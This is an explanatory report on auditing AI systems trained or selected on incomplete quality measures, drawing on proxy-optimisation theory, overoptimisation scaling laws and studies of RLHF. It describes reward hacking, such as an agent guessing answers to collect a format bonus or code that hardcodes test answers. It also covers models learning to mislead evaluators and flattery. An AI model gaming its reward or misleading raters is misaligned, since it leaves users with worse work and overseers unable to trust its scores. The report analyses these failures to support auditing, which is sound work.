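# Auditing AI systems that are optimised on an incomplete measure of quality

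## What does it mean to optimise a system on an incomplete measure of quality?

Developers improve most modern AI systems by raising a score. They train a model until its outputs score higher, generate several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, or compare several versions of the model and release the one that scores best. The score has to be something that a computer or a group of raters can produce many thousands of times, such as the share of tests passed or a reader's approval. It nearly always leaves out part of what people want from the system.

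The *target quality* of an output is everything that the people relying on the system want from it, whether or not anyone measures it. *Quality dimensions* are separable parts of target quality, such as accuracy, security and readability. The *proxy* is the score that stands in for target quality during training or selection, and an *unmeasured dimension* is one that has no effect on the proxy. *Hidden degradation* occurs when an unmeasured dimension gets worse while the proxy holds steady or rises. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the familiar example of recommender systems, where engineers who care about users' well-being optimise clicks or watch-time because they cannot easily measure well-being.

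### A coding agent and its tests

The running example is a coding agent, a language model that can operate a computer and receives programming tasks in ordinary English. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, describes a real one. The agent acts only by typing commands, and it may type hundreds before it finishes a task. The training system then runs the task's unit tests, which are small programs that call the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent receives a score of 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise, and nothing else about the code affects the score.

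Its users also want code that is secure, readable and easy to change. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) takes four dimensions (correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security) from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, and keeps them separate instead of combining them into one number. Correct code can still be insecure. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.

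Suppose the task is to write a function that looks up a customer's record by name. One program pastes the name directly into a database command, so a malicious user can type a command in place of a name and read the whole database. Another program blocks this attack by keeping the name separate from the command. The tests try a few ordinary names, so both programs return the right records and score 1.0.

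### How a score becomes optimisation

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. A language model's policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make better-scoring attempts more likely.

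Suppose the coding agent makes sixteen attempts at the customer task and four pass, giving an average score of 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, each passing attempt gets a push of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing attempt a push of −0.25. If three of the four passing programs contain the database hole, those three get the same +0.75 as the safe one. The method that Chang and colleagues use also discards any task on which all the attempts pass or all fail, because equal scores carry no signal. So once the agent passes a task every time, that task contributes nothing more to training, even if some of the passing programs are insecure.

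The scores come from two kinds of source. A *verifier* is a check that accepts or rejects an output. In training it is typically a program: it compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or it runs the unit tests. Verifiers range from weak ones, cheap and easy to fool, to strong ones that cost more and deserve more trust. A *reward model* is itself a trained model, and developers use one where no program can do the checking, for instance to judge whether an answer is helpful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally they train the language model to score well with the reward model. The standard fitting rule, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects*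 (2026) describes, treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either. If A scores two points higher, it predicts that the rater picks A about 88% of the time. Because the model learns from these choices, it can learn only what influenced them. If the raters never noticed the database hole, the hole didn't affect their choices, so the model can't learn about it from them.

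Developers know that this second kind of score is easier to game. Chang and colleagues run most of their hard-to-game rewards early and leave training on human-style preferences until last, so that the model spends less time training on a reward it can exploit. Lambert explains that developers also commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a *reference model*, the version from before this round of training. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not show which qualities have worsened along the way. The kind of score a project uses does not depend only on its subject matter. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) had a language model judge code repairs because most of the tasks came without an environment in which to run the code.

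Optimisation can also happen with no training at all. In *best-of-N* sampling the model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This looks harmless, since every candidate comes from the same unchanged model, but selection is pressure too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the pressure by setting one reward model to do the selecting and a separate "gold" one to play the true judge. The gold score followed the curve

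R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d grows with the distance between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are fitted constants. With both constants positive, the gold score rises until d reaches α/2β and falls after that, although the selecting score goes on rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise describes quality that first improves and then declines as N grows.

Choosing which version of a model to release is the same operation applied to whole models. Lambert reports that AI laboratories "hillclimb" on evaluations, meaning that they improve a model step by step on a chosen set of benchmarks. A team that trains ten candidates and releases the one with the best test results has done best-of-ten selection, even if it never used the test results in training.

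### What can be wrong with a proxy

Suppose that target quality is a weighted sum of dimensions such as correctness, security and readability, although this simplifies how people judge software. A proxy can then fail in three ways. It can measure a dimension with error, give it the wrong weight, or leave it out.

The coding agent's proxy contains error. Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, and *CodeMidas* (2026) collects evidence that the sample can be too small: expanded test suites have exposed wrong programs that the original suites passed, and researchers have documented incorrect repairs that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. Tests can also be too strict and reject good code. A subtler error comes from measuring something close to the goal instead of the goal itself. Pan and colleagues trained a simulated car to help traffic flow where a side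 road joins a highway, but scored it on average speed instead of average commute time. Small policies merged into the traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never slowed down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commute time because the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

A developer who scores more than one thing has to weight each score, and can choose the weights badly. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains on a sum, R = αR_func + βR_sec, in which the first term rewards working code and the second uses the findings of Bandit, an automatic scanner for security flaws. If β is too small, security hardly affects the reward, but if it is too large, the highest-scoring program may be one that does almost nothing, since a scanner finds few flaws in trivial code. Kadam's review of 628 studies found reinforcement learning that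 produced trivial code when it optimised a single automatic quality signal.

Omitting a dimension from a quality measure is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero. But it makes an audit much harder than a bad weight does, because the records contain no scores for that dimension. When a dimension is scored but badly weighted, anyone who disagrees with the weight can recompute the total.

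There is limited evidence on how much each fault matters in practice. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated settings and found that, for five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the policies grew larger. Of the four proxies that underweighted a term, only one had this effect, though another eventually lowered the true reward with longer training. Both proxies that omitted a cost (the political cost of epidemic restrictions, the economic cost of diabetes treatment) lowered the true reward. The researchers designed all nine cases themselves, so the results cannot establish a general ranking of the faults, but they do show that a faulty proxy is sometimes good enough.

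*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards with contracts to explain why designers do not simply score everything. Contracts are almost never complete either. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday, for example, does not mention hurricanes. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through the ones they can foresee costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Reward designers face close parallels to these three problems, and the paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

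Sometimes it is better to leave criteria out. When Chang and colleagues trained their model to follow instructions, they scored only what a response had to contain. When they also scored desirable extras, with around ten criteria per task, the model gave long, repetitive answers that tried to address every criterion. Still, the coding agent's narrow reward is a design choice. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) surveys rewards that cover security, readability and human preference, including one that adds a preference score only after the code has run successfully. Each addition fills a gap but introduces a new measurement with its own error and weight.

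### Neglect and reward hacking

A system can score well despite low quality for two reasons. *Neglect* means effort shifts away from whatever the proxy does not score. *Reward hacking* means the system gets the score without doing the work the score was supposed to reflect. Writers often call both "reward hacking", but an auditor has to look for them in different places.

In the customer lookup example, a program that recognises the names in the tests and returns stored answers without looking anything up is a reward hack. Its score of 1.0 is false even as a measure of correctness. The program with the database hole is a case of neglect, because it does find customers and its score measures correctness accurately but doesn't account for the hole.

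Chang and colleagues encountered reward hacking when they trained an agent to research questions on the web. An early version of the reward included a bonus for answering in the required format, and the agent learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and made any positive reward depend on at least two successful uses of a tool. They acknowledge that an agent that already remembers the answer can still meet this requirement by making two searches it doesn't need, and they check the agent's logs for this.

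Neglect leaves no such evidence, because no single output has to look like cheating. It also doesn't require intent. If safe code takes extra steps, and each step could break a test, careless attempts will pass slightly more often and training will favour them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives a general version of this result, in which the system under-invests most in the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. If safe code takes no extra steps, this pressure disappears, and security may improve, worsen or stay the same. Neglect is therefore a tendency, and its size has to be measured.

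The Amazon recipe may be a small example. Its coding stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 65.6 to 67.8. Two later stages rewarded other things, and the finished model scored 65.6 again. The evidence is thin, because scores on another coding benchmark rose over the same two stages, and Lambert cites standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points for evaluations of this type, so part of the fall may be noise. The developers could see the fall because they measured it, but they report no measure of how readable the agent's code is.

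The general idea behind both failures is called Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control what happens next. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's later work on universities, as *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* recounts.

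### What an audit adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for rigorous evaluation and verification by third parties with deep access to non-public information. This report uses the word more broadly. An *audit* here is a check, separate from the score used to optimise a system, that someone makes to learn the system's target quality. Either an outside firm or the developer's own staff can do one.

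An audit is meant to inform people, whereas the training reward is meant to change the system. The reward therefore has to run on every attempt, and one stage of the Amazon recipe needs 3,072 attempts for a single training step. An audit can run once, on a hundred programs, with a security engineer reading each one. But developers can easily turn the engineer's verdicts into another proxy for quality, either by training on them or by releasing whichever version the engineer likes best.

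A routine benchmark can miss flaws that an incomplete measure leaves out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Developers try to keep those tasks out of the training data to guard against *overfitting*, in which a model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes this from *over-optimisation*, in which the model improves on the measure, even on new examples, but the measure diverges from what people wanted. New tasks cannot reveal over-optimisation if they are scored in the same way as the training tasks. Chang and colleagues trained their coding agent on tests and then evaluated it on two coding benchmarks that also run tests, along with checks on mathematics, instruction-following and competitive programming. A security flaw would have lowered those scores only if it also made an answer wrong. Research on improving code has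 a similar gap. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any quality dimension beyond the one they were trying to improve.

The reason is largely cost. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test-based score as arriving "instantly and for nearly free". Tests for agents cost more, because every attempt needs a fresh simulated computer, but still little compared with an afternoon of an engineer's time. An auditor may therefore find that the developer has millions of these scores and no expert review of the code. Before optimisation, the scores might have been decent evidence of the qualities they don't measure, since programmers who get the details right often write tidy, safe code as well. They are the auditor's cheapest evidence, but optimisation changes them more than any other evidence. Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking occurred even though true and proxy rewards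 were strongly correlated in most of their settings.

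## Why does optimising the metric reduce the qualities it leaves out?

The basic explanation comes from the economics of pay. Most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one of them draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this idea to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage. In the standard theory, tying pay to results gets more work from employees but also makes them carry the risk of bad luck, and Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this left the prevalence of fixed wages a puzzle. Their model can account for fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentives.

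Suppose a teacher divides the day between preparing pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity. The school can measure only test results, so it pays a salary plus a bonus that works out at a fixed amount for each hour of test preparation. If the teacher cares only about pay and tiredness, and finds both tasks equally tiring, they will spend the whole day on tests, however small the bonus. Without the bonus, the teacher has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the day as the school asks. The school loses any extra hours the bonus would have encouraged, but it gets some of both kinds of work. Real teachers care about more than pay, so in practice the shift towards test preparation would be partial.

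Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that employees arrive with interests of their own, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal, so in principle the system needs no extra incentive to cooperate. They argue that the conflict of interest returns whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then acts on the reward. Like an employee, an AI system also has limited resources. A coding agent can do only so much computing in one attempt, so looking for security holes leaves less for getting the tests to pass.

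### Effort and reward in a trained system

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang formalise this argument for AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An output has N quality dimensions, and the evaluation covers K of them. People give the quality qᵢ on dimension i a weight wᵢ, so target quality is the sum of the wᵢqᵢ. The system has a budget B of effort to divide among the dimensions, and effort eᵢ produces quality qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ). More effort always raises quality, but each extra unit raises it less than the one before.

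Wang and Huang then assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different weights, which they call effective weights:

measured dimension: w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured dimension: w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the dimension's weight in the score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score drives behaviour, as opposed to goals the system has already absorbed. Near λ = 0 the system does what people want, and near λ = 1 only the score matters. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation. They claim only that a language model's choices fit this description, not that the model literally solves the problem. Researchers could test the fit by varying the model's budget and seeing whether its choices stay consistent.

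Their Proposition 1 is that unmeasured dimensions get less effort than they should, so target quality is below the best attainable. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. If an unmeasured dimension received more effort than in the ideal allocation, every other dimension would have to receive more too, because its ratio is at least as high, and the total would exceed the budget.

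Suppose people value two dimensions equally: passing tests, which the score measures, and security, which it doesn't. Let quality in each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it, with a total budget of 100, λ = 0.8, and all true and reward weights equal to 1. The effective weights are then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for passing tests and 0.2 for security. At the optimum, the last unit of effort brings the same weighted gain in both dimensions. That gain is w̃/(2√e), where w̃ is the effective weight and e is the effort, so effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, and passing tests gets 25 times as much effort as security.

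| | Ideal split | Split under the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on passing tests | 50 | 96.2 | |
| Effort on security | 50 | 3.8 | |
| Measured quality | 7.07 | 9.81 | +39% |
| Unmeasured quality | 7.07 | 1.96 | −72% |
| Total quality | 14.14 | 11.77 | −17% |

A developer who watches only the score sees the 39% rise.

The comparison here is with an ideal system, as in Proposition 1. Audits more often compare a system with its reference model. If that model already put 96 units into passing tests, training on the score would not reduce security further, although security would still be far below its best level.

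Wang and Huang call the ratio w̃ᵢ/wᵢ the *distortion index*, Dᵢ. In the example it is 1.0 for passing tests and 0.2 for security. They want developers to calculate it before release by listing the dimensions, asking experts or users how much each one matters, and measuring how strongly the reward model responds to each, either from its gradients or by altering outputs and watching the score. Developers would then monitor the dimensions with the highest and lowest indices. Wang and Huang use flattery as an illustration. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward model will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and satisfaction will have a high index. The procedure has a large gap for an auditor, because every unmeasured dimension has the same index, 1 − λ, so the index doesn't show which of them will suffer most.

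### Omission, and the number of scores

The distortion in Wang and Huang's model comes from its formula for effective weights, which gives some dimensions no reward at all. They present Proposition 1 as a consequence of axioms that nobody in the field should want to deny. One is that any evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality itself, but this axiom isn't enough to produce the result. Suppose the coding agent's score were a single number, equal to its test quality plus its security quality. Both effective weights would be 1, and effort would stay at 50/50. Optimising this score would do no harm, because it equals target quality.

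They consider the objection that one reward model could judge a whole attempt from end to end, and reply that a single score gives the system only one direction in which to improve and leaves all the others uncontrolled. A developer could answer that the others don't need to be controlled if that direction is the right one. Separate scores for every dimension don't guarantee that effort is divided properly either. If the example's score included security, but at a quarter of its proper weight, effort would still split 86 to 14. The practical worry remains, because to build a score equal to target quality, someone has to measure security well enough to include it.

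Wang and Huang also misread the index. Under their Corollary 1, a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 (part b) and too little if its index is below 1 (part c). In the example, passing tests has an index of exactly 1 and gets nearly twice its ideal effort. If its reward weight drops to 0.9, its index drops to 0.92. By the corollary it should then get too little effort, but it still gets 95.5 units, when the ideal is 50.

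The correct threshold is the budget multiplier under the effective weights divided by the budget multiplier under the true weights. A budget multiplier is the extra value that one more unit of effort would bring at the chosen allocation. In the original example the two multipliers are 0.051 and 0.071, so the threshold is 0.72. A dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 0.72 and too little if it is below. Because the threshold depends on all the weights together, it can also be well above 1. In an example with three equally valued dimensions, λ is still 0.8 and the reward weights are 1.1, 10 and 0. The dimension with weight 1.1 has an index of 1.08, but it gets about 2% of the effort instead of a third, because nearly all the effort goes to the dimension with weight 10.

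Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Each tool adds a quality dimension (did the agent use it correctly?), and many pairs of tools add another (did the agent pass the right output from one to the other?). If every pair counts, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. If developers check three dimensions per tool, they cover 55% of the dimensions for ten tools (30 of 55) but only 6% for a hundred (300 of 5,050). At that rate of checking, coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows.

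The counting works if each check covers one dimension, but a test of the finished program can catch a bad hand-over between two tools even if nobody wrote a check for that pair. More seriously, falling coverage doesn't imply rising damage, even in Wang and Huang's own model. In the square-root example with λ = 0.8, if every dimension has the same value, the system loses 17% of the quality it could have reached when half of the dimensions are measured. It loses 25% when one in six is measured, which is the worst case, but only 7% when one in a hundred is measured. This is because a few measured dimensions can absorb only so much effort, and the learned goals lead the system to spread the rest evenly. Wang and Huang treat the loss as growing whenever coverage shrinks, but Proposition 1 establishes only that there is some loss.

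Wang and Huang suggest testing the claim about tools directly by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring qualities outside the score. They leave such experiments to future work, so for now the claim has neither a valid proof nor supporting data.

### How low can an omitted quality go?

In the example, a little effort still goes into security because of learned goals. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine without such goals. A person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. A cost function C, which also rises with each attribute, limits which combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes. The machine changes the world step by step, by any feasible route, until the proxy is as high as possible.

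If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor (their Theorem 1). If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have finished.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the floors are, which Theorem 2 addresses. Its condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least u is *compact*. Loosely, nobody can push the world indefinitely far in any direction without making it either infeasible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually drive utility down to any given level, provided that the missing attribute's floor is low enough. The converse also holds, so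 if every incomplete proxy is this dangerous, the condition must be met. One way to satisfy it is a strong form of diminishing returns, in which the utility an attribute adds per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy made up of only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to 7.07 each and lowers the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. When they simulated the feed starting with high diversity and well-being, utility first rose, then levelled off and fell quickly. Every possible pair of attributes eventually produced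 a loss of utility when used as the proxy.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone, so optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether optimisation does harm or good. Compactness also rules out every utility function with a minimum value, yet proxies can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

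Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in any feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its floor. If this holds, Theorem 1 implies that maximising the proxy never reaches the best outcome. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some missing feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

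For the coding agent, Actual Balance means that code with no security at all is worse than today's code, no matter how many tests it passes. A security engineer could judge whether that is true without scoring either one, because the condition only requires ranking outcomes from worse to better. I think this makes it the more useful condition, since an auditor can ask someone whether it holds.

Neth turns the argument into a dilemma for decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function. A function that captures everything they value is too complicated to write down, but one simple enough to write down leaves features out, so maximising it eventually does harm. Neth applies this to cost–benefit analysis and effective altruism, whose metrics are proxies on this view. All these results concern the long run, and without further assumptions they don't show how soon the harm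 arrives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. The second is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while if the machine moves slowly and lowers a missing attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without that last assumption, the safest policy is to switch the machine off at once. Combining the remedies works best. If the machine trades only the most valuable attributes against the least valuable in each round and leaves the rest unchanged, the process converges on the best feasible state.

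Neth objects that these remedies require measurements that weren't available, which is why a proxy was used. Nobody can hold security constant without a way to notice when it changes. Neth's more modest proposal is to optimise until things get worse overall, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down, but even that is hard to know when effects are delayed or something else is changing at the same time.

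### Why true quality often rises first

Neth's example also shows why early results can mislead. At (2, 2), the world has spare resources, so happiness can rise to 4 while beauty stays at 2, which lifts the total from 4 to 6. Raising happiness by the last 0.25 then eliminates all of the remaining beauty, and the total drops to 4.25 even though the proxy has risen throughout.

The best-of-N curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has the same shape. Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion on its preferences, and optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed a slightly different formula:

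R(d) = d(α − β log d)

With this formula, the gold score peaks at 37% of the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared, compared with 50% for best-of-N. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the damage. Penalising drift from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

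Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, each extra point of proxy score brings Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true quality on average, or half a point when the variances are equal. The noise slows the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the reward model's mistakes on outputs unlike those it learned from. For instance, it might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They compare this with the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but they didn't remove a particular quality from the proxy. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for omission as its cause.

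The models in that study are now old, but later work has found the same pattern in training methods that skip the reward model and learn directly from preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's choices between answers as the measure of true quality. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

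Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more preference data would help. In their theoretical model the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the square of the distance d, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit. The logarithm also makes data a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37%.

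Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), which accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of existing outputs, and left trained systems and human raters to later work. Their set-up also favours the proxy, because all the preferences came from the gold model and so everything that counted towards true quality could influence the data. If human raters never notice a dimension of quality, collecting more comparisons from them won't add it to the data.

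### When omitted qualities hold up

Effort on the measured task sometimes improves the unmeasured one as well. A coding agent that simplifies its program to get the tests to pass may also make it easier to read. If each unit of effort on passing tests in the earlier example also counted as half a unit of effort on the unmeasured quality, the system would put all 100 units into passing tests, and so would a system with the true weights. Compared with a 50/50 split, the unmeasured quality would fall by 18% instead of 72%, and total quality would rise by 8.5%. Wang and Huang accept that shared effort weakens the distortion but say it can't remove it unless the dimensions are perfectly correlated. In this example it does remove it, because the actual allocation is the ideal one. The unmeasured quality still falls, so an auditor who finds a fall has not yet shown that the optimisation was a mistake.

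Correlation with the metric in past data gives an omitted quality weaker protection. In an example from Gao and colleagues, length correlates with quality because informative answers are longer, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. A correlation is more likely to survive optimisation if it comes from work the system still has to do to get the score. A quality that sometimes affects the score is safer still, because it has a small reward weight.

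Spare resources help too, as they did in the move from (2, 2) to (4, 2), and a larger budget has a similar effect. In the square-root example, security gets 3.8% of the effort, so a system with thirteen times the budget would put as much effort into security as the ideal system did with 100 units. If a developer makes a model more capable and also trains it harder on tests, security may improve even though its share of the effort has fallen sharply. In that case, a comparison with the older model would show no decline in security, even though the code would be much less secure than the new model could make it.

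Goals that the system has already learned can matter more than any of this. With λ at 0.2 instead of 0.8, effort in the example splits 61 to 39, security falls by 12%, and total quality falls by only 0.6%. Wang and Huang describe developers who record an agent's failures in instruction files and later train the model on the corrections, which lowers λ for the qualities concerned. This works only for failures somebody has noticed. Their model also treats λ as fixed during optimisation, so it doesn't cover cases where further training on the score gradually erodes the goals that protected security.

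## Which unmeasured qualities are most at risk?

The distortion index in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* has the same value for every unmeasured quality, so an auditor can't use it to decide which to check first. Five properties help, and the auditor can judge all of them before running any tests. How much effort a quality takes and how much it competes with the score affect how strongly optimisation reduces it. The other three properties affect whether ratings counteract that reduction: raters may be unable to see the quality, it may show only later or rarely, or it may matter mostly to people who don't rate. These criteria follow from the reasoning in the previous section, not from an experiment that ranked qualities by how far they fell, so an auditor can use them to decide where to look but not to predict the size of a loss.

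### What makes a quality exposed

The more effort a quality takes, the more effort a system can redirect to raising its score by neglecting it. Wang and Huang give formatting as an example of a quality that takes little effort and factual accuracy as one that takes a lot. In the earlier square-root example, security ended up 72% below its ideal level. If every level of security took four times as much effort to reach, the shortfall would be 78%, and if it took a quarter as much, the shortfall would be 58%. An assistant that writes market reports can add headings with almost no effort, but checking each figure against its source might take longer than writing the report. If raters reward only how the report reads, the assistant is likely to cut the checking first.

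An unmeasured quality competes most with the score when one output can't satisfy both. A model can't both answer a question and decline to answer it, so if only right answers earn points, the model gives up a chance of a point whenever it honestly says "I don't know". Declining takes almost no effort, so an auditor who looked only at the effort a quality requires would miss this risk.

Raters can reward only what they notice. Someone who rates a summary of a long contract without reading the contract can't tell that the summary leaves out the termination fee. The omission may even raise the rating, because a shorter summary can read better.

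Qualities that take time to appear are at risk because training needs a score soon after each attempt. *Building less-flawed metrics* observes that people would ideally like metrics to be free and immediate but often get expensive and out-of-date ones. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a ranking system that was meant to find useful content but learned to attract easy clicks. Clicks rose while retention and users' trust gradually fell, and the problem took several weeks to discover. Pandey is an independent researcher describing an unnamed system, so the case illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one program in a thousand deletes a customer's files, a batch of sixteen attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including such a program, so most training steps provide no information about the fault.

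The loss can also harm people who have no say in the score. A landlord who asks an assistant to draft a reply to a tenant will judge the draft by how well it serves the landlord. If it misstates the tenant's rights, the mistake harms the tenant, who never rates the draft.

### Correctness and persuasiveness

A rater who is short of time may judge an answer by how convincing it is because its correctness is too hard to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this worse. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and to argue for its answers. One version learned from a reward model built for this task, and another from a general reward model based on users' preferences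 between chatbots. A second 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. There were 250 questions per task, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. Their approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming, while correctness hardly improved. On questions that both versions got wrong, the share of outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't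 explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that "major bugs" had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, though the commenter disagrees.

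The two sides could reasonably argue about the programming reward, which used only the easiest two of about 34 tests per problem. Wen and colleagues chose it because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. But a model could write many bad programs that pass two easy tests.

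An auditor shouldn't use this study's percentages to predict losses in another system, and should be equally cautious about its finding on detection. A method that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues trained. If bugs shaped those models, nobody can tell how far that failure generalises. The study's basic comparison is still worth copying, because it measures approval and correctness separately on the same outputs, and a developer who records only approval can't tell when the two diverge.

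### Admitting uncertainty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep making things up partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. If a model that knows nothing about people's birthdays guessed 365 of them, it would gain about one point and make about 364 false statements.

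A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. A guess then earns an average of

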